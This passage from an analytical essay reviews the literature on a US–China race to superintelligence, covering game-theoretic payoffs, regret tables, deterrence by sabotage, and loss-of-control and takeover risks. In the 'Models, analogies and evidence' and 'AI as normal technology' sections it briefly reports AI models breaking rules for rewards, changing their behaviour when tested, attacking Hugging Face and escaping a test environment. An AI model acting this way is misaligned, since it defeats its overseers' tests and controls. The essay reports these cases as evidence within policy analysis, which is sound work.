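This result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed 50%, and if it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how a state could reasonably race. Suppose American leaders think that building ASI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, but that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as the catastrophe. A state that puts its survival first will build it. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building ASI to below 10%.

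Whether a race would lead to war is also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing too, but they give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They consider an attack more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

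### Dangers that remain after somebody wins

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner of a race would still be in danger. They list five possible catastrophes:

- an AGI with the wrong goals takes over;
- people use an obedient AGI to dominate the world;
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- one disruption after another weakens societies until they collapse; and
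- people hand decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer control much.

Alignment research, which aims to make AI act as its developers intend, would by itself prevent only a takeover by an AGI with the wrong goals. Preventing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to establish however fast AI improves. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about those laws harder.

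Supporters of racing reasonably reply that safety research itself depends on progress in AI. Researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and those systems may eventually do much of the research. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one.

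Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables are less convincing. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because winning might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, since it gives the same payoff if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races.

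Their conclusion therefore needs a separate claim, which they also defend, that a state's choice affects its rival's. If the rival is certain to race when the first state races, holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival would hold back in return is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to bring extra benefits, which would raise the value of both holding back. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

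Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare racing with other courses governments could take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and think that building ASI soon would by default lead to loss of control, probably followed by human extinction. The table shows their ratings of four risks.

| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
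|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | States build the means to stop AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | States slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

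In Barnett and Scher's table, the halt does at least as well as the alternatives on every risk. But the ratings are their own judgements, they both favour a halt, and they seem to be rating one that works. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, as a drawback, and the table has no row for a halt that one state secretly breaks. They also say that a halt isn't a complete strategy, since it could take decades of research before anyone could safely resume.

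Barnett and Scher's "off switch" supports the low-regret argument better than the halt itself. It means building the technical and legal capacity to stop AI development before deciding whether to stop, which would prepare for binding limits. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want this capacity, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists four things that reduce the risks: global cooperation, security against theft, the ability to slow down or halt, and alignment research. A country can secure its own models against theft and pay for alignment research without a treaty. Comparing cooperation with an all-out race therefore overstates the benefit of cooperation.

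### Could a long lead replace an agreement?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because AI is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the country could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" for safety. A developer two years ahead could spend one year on alignment and still finish first. The United States could also use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime on its own terms.

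The race model gives this some support. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so the winner is reckless if its lead is small and perfectly safe if its lead is as large as e. A lead can be better than cooperation if rivals would refuse or break any agreement, but only if it lasts longer than the necessary safety work and the leader uses it for that work. America's estimated eight-month lead would be enough if the work takes six months, but if it takes three years, only an agreement that rivals keep could provide the time.

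Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner didn't clearly explain how the plan would work. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war raises the more basic problem that a rival could become desperate if the leader's lead were long enough to make it careful.

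The lead may also be hard to keep. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would stop a determined effort by a powerful state to steal a model's weights. Reaching that level would take much longer than a few months. A thief who copies the weights gets most of the benefit without paying for training. Better security would strengthen the case for a protective lead, and a government could improve security whether or not it wanted to race.

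### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a race is extremely dangerous. They expect loss of control if developers let AI research run itself at full speed with today's safeguards. They fear that officials would accept a chance of disaster above 10% rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

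"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on deterrence rather than trust, through what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking its data centres, so no state would try. Each state can enforce this plan alone, which is an advantage over a treaty if governments won't sign one or admit inspectors. The plan also suits the way AI is built now, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

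Deterrence could stop working as the technology changes. Barnett and Scher point out that it requires developers' security to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see in and do damage. If developers used AI to fix security flaws, cyberattacks might fail, leaving missiles as the only threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training a forbidden system there, which would risk nuclear war. They also expect better algorithms eventually to make huge data centres unnecessary, which might leave no obvious target to attack.

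Rendall and colleagues think deterrence deserves further study. It could lead to nuclear war, but so could racing, and they can't say which risk is greater. Better algorithms would weaken both deterrence and a treaty. Rendall and colleagues accept that limits could fail in the long run, once people can build ASI on ordinary hardware, so both approaches may only buy time. Deterrence would probably also work better with some preparatory cooperation, because states would need to agree on which projects are forbidden and would need an incident channel even more than they do now.

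There is little historical evidence that such threats would work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons.

### Getting through without slowing down

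Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims to undermine the belief that drives the race, that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country can withstand an AI-assisted attack and counter a rival's new weapons, the rival has less to gain from attacking, and the country has less to fear from coming second.

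Rideout is better than binding limits when rivals won't cooperate and the main danger is aggression by a state with better AI. It also does well in futures like Jackson's, where AI causes accidents but no catastrophe. It is much weaker against loss of control. A resilient power grid might survive an attack by a rogue AI of modest ability, but resilience doesn't stop anyone from building an ASI that could defeat every defence.

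Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give reason to doubt that resilience can keep up even with human attackers. A virus can spread while doctors are still looking for a treatment, and power and water systems may run software with known flaws for years because operators can't easily interrupt service to fix them. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about a strategy based on defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. The objection is weaker for software that its makers update often, such as web browsers. A government can also pursue both Rideout and an agreement at the same time.

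### Models, analogies and evidence

The evidence that advanced AI could be dangerous has become more direct. Rendall and colleagues cite the official and independent reports on the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain rewards in training or testing. They add that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. These observations make a dangerous future more plausible, but they don't show that an agreement between states would prevent it.

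There is also some evidence that competition weakens caution. Rendall and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of falling behind competitors. But politicians might oppose regulation even without a foreign rival, so this argument may be partly an excuse.

Evidence of a race between governments is weaker. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no such race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. If governments are not yet racing, cooperation could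 help prevent a race. But much of today's hurry would then come from competition between American companies, which Washington could regulate without China's consent.

The claim that racing leads to war rests mainly on reasoning about what states would do and on comparisons to nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly started a military conflict, but the players didn't face the risks of a real war. The nuclear comparison is imperfect too, because governments can count missiles far more easily than they can measure what an AI system can do.

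More models are appearing, including one that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This literature is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Leonard Dung co-wrote that paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

It is reasonable to believe that binding limits would reduce the danger if states kept to them. The case for limits is strongest if careful work could remove the danger. It is harder to justify the claim that limits would reduce the danger greatly, because nobody has measured how much time an agreement would gain or how much safer that time would make AI. Joint safety research has a more direct benefit. It restricts nobody, and Rendall and colleagues argue that it would raise the chance that whoever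 builds ASI first knows how to align it. The first developer would still have to use that knowledge, which might be difficult if doing so meant losing a race.

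## The cost of cooperation if AI proves mild or beneficial

The second premise of the low-regret argument is that people lose little from cooperation if AI doesn't prove dangerous. How true this is depends on why AI isn't dangerous. If progress stalls near today's abilities, a treaty on far more capable systems would have almost nothing to restrict. If AI keeps improving but spreads slowly, people would wait years for most of the benefits even without limits. People would lose the most from limits if superintelligence is achievable and easy to control, because the limits would hold back cures and wealth.

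### Delayed medicine and growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use, with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. With these growth and risk figures, people should keep using AI until v reaches 10.

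As people get richer, v rises, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast depends on risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If it is 2, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, AI isn't worth using. Jones made up both yearly figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

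In a second version, the risk is taken only once, and AI may also reduce deaths from other causes. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When risk aversion is 2, unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, but halving the death rate makes the acceptable risk six times as large. A person can use only a limited amount of money, whereas a longer life offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. Most of the regret from restricting a safe AI would therefore come from lost medical progress.

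These figures compare using AI with never using it, whereas limits might only delay it. Jones doesn't calculate how harmful a delay would be, but we can work it out from his equations. With a risk aversion of 2, waiting five years for a safe AI is as bad as accepting a 0.9% chance of extinction, or 3.1% if the AI would halve the death rate. Suppose an AI that would halve the death rate carries a 10% risk of extinction today. Waiting five years would be worthwhile if safety research in that time lowered the risk below about 7.6%.

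Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In 2025, Houlden announced that the original code contained an error and that, with the error corrected, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that delay would do much more harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom expects a safe superintelligence to cure ageing. He assumes that this would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33%.

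Bostrom also considers how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. In his basic model, people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. At that point, another year of research would save fewer lives than ordinary deaths would take. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch should come when the risk is about 19%. If research halves the risk every year, it should come at about 3.4%. Starting from a 50% risk, this means waiting about nine years in the slower case and four in the faster one.

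Many people would find a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone reckless. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He deliberately counts only people already alive, so the models leave out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born.

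Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. The 91% figure applies only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it, so it doesn't justify taking that risk when a few years of research could reduce it.

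The benefit of a pause also depends on its timing. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built an AGI they can study, but before they release it widely. A pause of a few months at that point could improve safety more than the same pause today. This favours an agreement triggered by a capability threshold over immediate limits. If tests then showed that the AI was safe, the pause could end quickly.

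Fist and Khan argue in the IFP proposals that pacing need not slow innovation as a whole, because the people and computing power it frees could go into applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a good defense of a narrow limit if existing models can help find the cures. If the cures require a much more capable general system, patients would still have to wait for it.

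Preparatory cooperation delays none of this, so its main direct cost is money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that the chance of extinction is 1%, that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times annual consumption, and that spending 1% more on safety lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01% of its current level. On these assumptions, it would be worth spending 1.8% of consumption on safety (1% × 180 × 0.01). In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. According to Stanford GSB (2026), that is more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

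By comparison, the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the government's AI testing centre is tiny. But Jones's result depends on the spending being effective, and in his model the best amount to spend is zero in some cases where the risk is low and safety measures barely work. Nobody has measured how much diplomacy reduces the risk, so the low cost of the talks is a better argument for them than his result.

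### What a rival could learn

Work on safety can also help a rival build better AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements to train a model to behave as its developers want, which can also make it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses four ways cooperation on safety research could backfire. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about something other than AI, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. The table summarises the paper's discussion of four areas of research.

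| Area | Example | Main danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival plants a hidden flaw | Limit what inspectors can see and publish the design |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries write standards to suit themselves | Keep to subjects that everyone already understands |
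| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Share only general testing software |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's ability to launch cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or ways to make models more capable | Begin with less sensitive tests, such as for bias |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can often confirm a claim a country has already made without revealing anything else. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into a common form.

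Evaluations are riskier because a tester wants to find out the most a model can do. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A country that shared a similar discovery as part of a safety test would also improve its rival's models. A precise test for a dangerous ability could even help someone develop that ability, by showing whether they were making progress.

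Verification has its own dangers, since a country could plant a backdoor in a jointly designed checking device and use it to fake compliance with an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these devices in public and paying people who find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide but wouldn't rule one out.

The study relies on expert judgement and doesn't measure how often leaks happen. It also doesn't compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest area might not be the most useful. But it suggests an order for the talks between the United States and China. IFP's proposed guidelines and verification research fall mostly in the two easier areas. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could be safe if it covers only when developers should test their models, but risky if it also covers the dangerous test questions.

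American and Chinese researchers already share some knowledge. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. China has also been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. Official cooperation would therefore transfer less new knowledge than it would between countries with no contact, although governments could share secrets that academics don't have.

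The United States shared safety technology with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Today's AI safety methods may be harder to separate from the systems they protect.

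If AI proves mild, a rival gains little from learning how to build a slightly better model. Leaks about AI itself would therefore do most damage in futures where AI gives a country great power. Leaks about data centre security or weaknesses in a power grid would do harm in any future. Inspections under binding limits are more likely than talks about common definitions to expose such information.

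### Limits that become permanent

An international body that could stop AI development would be powerful even if AI turned out to be harmless. Whoever controlled it could block rivals' projects while approving their own, or use its monitoring system against political opponents. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a brief pause could become a permanent ban. If one country bans advanced AI, developers elsewhere can continue, but they could not under a tightly enforced worldwide ban.

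Bostrom describes how the launch of advanced AI could be delayed endlessly without anyone planning it. Officials could keep postponing it, as a swimmer keeps putting off entering cold water, because the danger seems immediate and the benefits seem distant. The people in charge may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting several decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition among many developers would probably prevent this. He is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion.

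In Jones's model, with risk aversion set at 2, never using a safe AI that would halve the death rate is as bad as a 29% chance of extinction, while delaying it by five years is as bad as a 3.1% chance. A one-in-eight chance that a five-year limit becomes permanent would therefore add more to the expected loss than the planned delay itself.

A sunset clause, under which limits end on a fixed date unless members renew them, would reduce this risk. Bostrom considers a similar arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. But members can come to renew the limits routinely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A sunset clause could also end the limits just when AI was becoming dangerous.

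Dividing control would make abuse harder. One body could inspect data centres and another could decide whether a project was dangerous, while national governments enforced the decision. The CIGI convention divides some of these functions, but its joint laboratory would put the most capable systems in one place. A body that couldn't build AI itself would have less to gain from stopping others from building it.

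If any major power can veto new limits on AI, the international body that sets them may be unable to act against a real danger. But if ending a limit requires every major power's consent, one country could make it permanent. A reasonable compromise is to let a large majority impose limits for a short time and require broader agreement to renew them. This makes a mistaken limit easier to end, but lets a few countries end one that is still needed by blocking its renewal.

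Preparatory bodies can be captured too, although with smaller consequences. Countries sometimes use international standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that world trade rules in practice give Chinese officials cover for making foreign companies in China follow standards that favour Chinese firms. They consider such misuse an exception, and the most influential standards bodies continue to work well. An AI testing standard could still favour companies that already use the chosen test, even if nobody has the power to forbid AI.

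Doing without an international body could also concentrate power. Fist and Khan worry that a company whose internal models are far ahead of any the public can use could gain great economic and political influence. This is a good reason to accept some international control if AI advances very fast. But if AI stays mild, no company is likely to gain such a lead, so a powerful regulator would be much harder to justify.

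### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will soon become a separate superintelligent power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. Factories, for example, took decades to gain the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise production around them.

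Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them. A model may improve in months, while a hospital takes years to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. This delay gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system can access.

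The main policy claim in "AI as Normal Technology" is that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Restricting who may build advanced models would concentrate the technology in a few companies. Many services would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. Such restrictions also become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper.

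They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. In one of their examples, phishing, a request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a criminal. Email providers and web browsers can still block the attack, whichever model wrote the message. Like IFP's resilience measures, these defences are useful even if AI stays mild.

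Their view doesn't require AI research to be slow, since a very capable model can still take years to change how people work. But their confidence in ordinary methods of control is harder to defend after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July. They could reply that the escape is a reason to improve computer security rather than restrict AI development. That reply is reasonable for this incident, but it would be much less reassuring if future models could defeat the improved security too.

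Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather more evidence about AI's risks and failures. Some preparatory cooperation would help. An incident channel could reveal accidents in another country, and a common definition would make reports easier to compare. Someone who accepts their view can therefore support these measures while opposing a treaty that restricts advanced models.

But even modest cooperation could distract governments from resilience. A minister who can point to regular talks with China may feel less pressure to pay for better security in hospitals. Senior officials also have limited time, and an AI summit attracts more attention than replacing old software. No one seems to have measured the size of this effect. Governments could reduce it by funding resilience separately and not counting diplomatic meetings as progress on domestic defences.

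Bostrom suggests that calls for a pause might instead increase funding for safety research, because politicians would see the research as a more acceptable alternative. But he warns that if governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later when it would help. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could discredit people who warned of a danger that hadn't arrived. An incident channel that turns out to be unnecessary is much less likely to cause this backlash.

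### Which costs come with preparation

The costs of preparatory cooperation and binding limits differ in kind as well as size.

| Cost if AI proves mild or beneficial | Preparatory cooperation | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed medicine and growth | None directly | Potentially very large if AI is safe and could cure many diseases |
| Knowledge passing to a rival | Small for protocols, larger for sensitive tests | Larger, because inspectors enter data centres |
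| Abuse or permanence | Biased standards, or a body that seeks more power | Control over who may build AI, perhaps permanently |
| Less resilience | Lost attention and false reassurance | The same, plus dependence on fewer AI providers |

The second premise is therefore plausible for preparatory cooperation that avoids the most sensitive tests, but false for broad limits if superintelligence would have been safe. An agreement with a capability threshold falls between the two, because it causes an expensive delay only if AI reaches the threshold and proves harmless.

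Preparation could also lead governments to adopt limits they don't need. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, the loss in a mild future was 5 for preparation and 60 for immediate limits. If preparation had a 10% chance of leading to limits that also resulted in a loss of 60, its expected loss in that future would be 10.5. The chance would have to be above 27% for the expected loss to exceed 20, which was preparation's largest regret in the original example.

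## Rival states that can refuse or cheat

The regret tables so far are built as if a rival's behaviour, like the weather, didn't depend on the policy chosen. But China's leaders would decide whether to keep an agreement partly by watching the United States, and American leaders would be watching China. A policy can therefore change how a rival behaves, and so which column of the table applies.

In the earlier example with invented payoffs, if AI was dangerous, preparation gained 80 when rivals complied and lost 10 when they cheated, while immediate limits gained 100 or lost 20. If rivals have a 50% chance of complying under either policy, immediate limits average 40 and preparation averages 35. But preparation might produce ways to check whether rivals comply. If these checks raise the chance of compliance to 70%, and rivals comply with unchecked limits only 30% of the time, preparation averages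 53 and immediate limits average 16.

One way to fix the table is to have each column describe how a rival would respond to each policy. The version below covers only futures where AI is dangerous and assumes that preparation produces checks that work.

| Policy | Rival keeps its word | Rival complies only if checked | Rival always cheats | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
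| Prepare, then add checked limits | 80 | 80 | −10 | 20 |
| Unchecked limits now | 100 | −20 | −20 | 100 |

Preparation still has the smallest maximum regret, but the middle column now makes unchecked limits as bad as doing nothing. In the table, the rival's character is still fixed. If both sides are making this calculation, each has to work out what the other will do, which is the subject of game theory.

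### A race with no regret

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the race between the United States and China has this structure. In their model, each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a baseline speed or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one country builds AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less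 than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risks of misuse, loss of control and war.

Accelerating alone therefore brings a country an expected gain of

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs it c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25%, so that the gain is 20. The table gives the payoffs when c is 10, with the American payoff first.

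| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| US accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both accelerate and each gets 50, when each could have had 60 if neither had accelerated.

Accelerating also has zero regret in each column, so an analyst who computed regrets for the United States alone would recommend it. An analyst who did the same for China would also recommend accelerating. A policy can therefore have zero regret for each state separately and still leave both worse off than an agreement would.

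The stag hunt is a different game, which takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the one who stays gets nothing. Neither wants to leave if the other will stay. In the RAND model, the race becomes a stag hunt when c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone. If c is 30 and the other numbers stay the same, the payoffs are as follows.

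| Stag hunt | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| US accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Each country now does best by matching the other's choice, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. If both countries hold back, or both race, neither can do better by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

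A country should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. In the RAND model, the confidence it needs is the gain from accelerating alone divided by c. With a gain of 20, that is two-thirds if c is 30 and 20% if c is 100. If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the formula gives 200%, so no amount of trust is enough. The stag hunt payoffs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* require a confidence of 50%, and Katzke and Futerman's require 11%. All of these figures come from made-up payoffs.

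Minimax regret does badly in the stag hunt too. Holding back has a regret of 20 if China accelerates, and accelerating has a regret of 10 if China holds back, so minimizing the maximum regret means accelerating. If both countries follow this rule, each gets 30 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. Under the rule, they would hold back only if c were above 40, the point at which a 50% chance of the other country cooperating is enough to justify holding back.

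### Which game describes AI?

For the prisoner's dilemma to apply, winning must be worth much more than coming second, hurrying must greatly improve the chance of winning, and the extra danger from hurrying must be fairly small. The stag hunt applies if the extra danger outweighs the advantage of hurrying. Both governments must also believe that it does, because one sceptical government is enough to prevent cooperation. If Washington thinks c is 10 and Beijing thinks it is 30, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will accelerate because it expects Washington to.

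This gives preparatory cooperation a use that the regret tables leave out. Shared tests and incident reports could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. They would help if the evidence showed that hurrying is very dangerous. If the evidence were reassuring, a government that had been holding back might start to race, though this would be less of a problem if the evidence were correct.

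The RAND model makes the pessimistic assumption that one country's acceleration alone brings the full cost c. A country facing a racing rival might as well race too, so both countries racing remains an equilibrium however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might create more danger than one. If the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the cost in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

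They mention other assumptions that could change the result. The country that comes second might do better by copying the winner. A country that hurries might cause an accident that turns the public against AI, and so lose the race. The United States may also care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about putting AI to use. If China valued coming first less than the United States did, China could be in a stag hunt while the United States was in a prisoner's dilemma.

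*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two reasons why competing AI companies go too fast. Each company bears only part of the harm its speed could cause, and each hopes to win a prize from its rivals. In a worked example, the hurdle for slowing down is 8.3% a month for a racing company, 33 times the hurdle for companies that choose their speed together. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing company's hurdle, and the harm that falls on others accounts for 0.5. If the same were true of states, an agreement to share the gains from AI might slow the race more than making each state pay for the harm it causes.

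### Cheating when the race takes years

Countries can change their speed over time, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which both choose again in every round until one builds AGI. Each can then threaten to race permanently if the other ever races.

If we ignore any income before AGI arrives, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table mean that a country that breaks the truce gains 10 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and loses 10 if the rival responds first. With a 10% chance of AGI each month, the truce holds if the rival would notice the cheating and respond within six months, because AGI then has only a 47% chance of arriving first. If the rival took seven months, that chance would be 52% and cheating would bring an expected gain. In the model, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any round however fast the countries go. If cheating brings AGI closer, as it probably would,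 the rival would have to respond sooner for the truce to hold.

Income earned before AGI arrives can also destroy cooperation. In the stag hunt table, a country whose rival holds back gets 10 more by holding back than by accelerating. If there is a 10% chance of AGI each round, an average of nine rounds pass before it arrives. A country that earned just over 1 extra per round by accelerating would make up the difference, so it would have reason to accelerate unless it feared retaliation. This temptation is realistic because AI companies already sell each new model they build. Abraham and colleagues find cooperation easiest to sustain when the cautious approach earns more in the meantime, which might happen if customers avoided unreliable systems.

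RAND's later paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. Root models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and sudden "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible once the model includes dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals.

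Repetition can support cooperation in the first study but makes matters worse in the second. It probably helps when each country expects to gain more from future restraint than from an immediate attack. In both studies, a shared danger has to be large before cooperation becomes attractive. Neither estimates the size of that danger, so they can't establish whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

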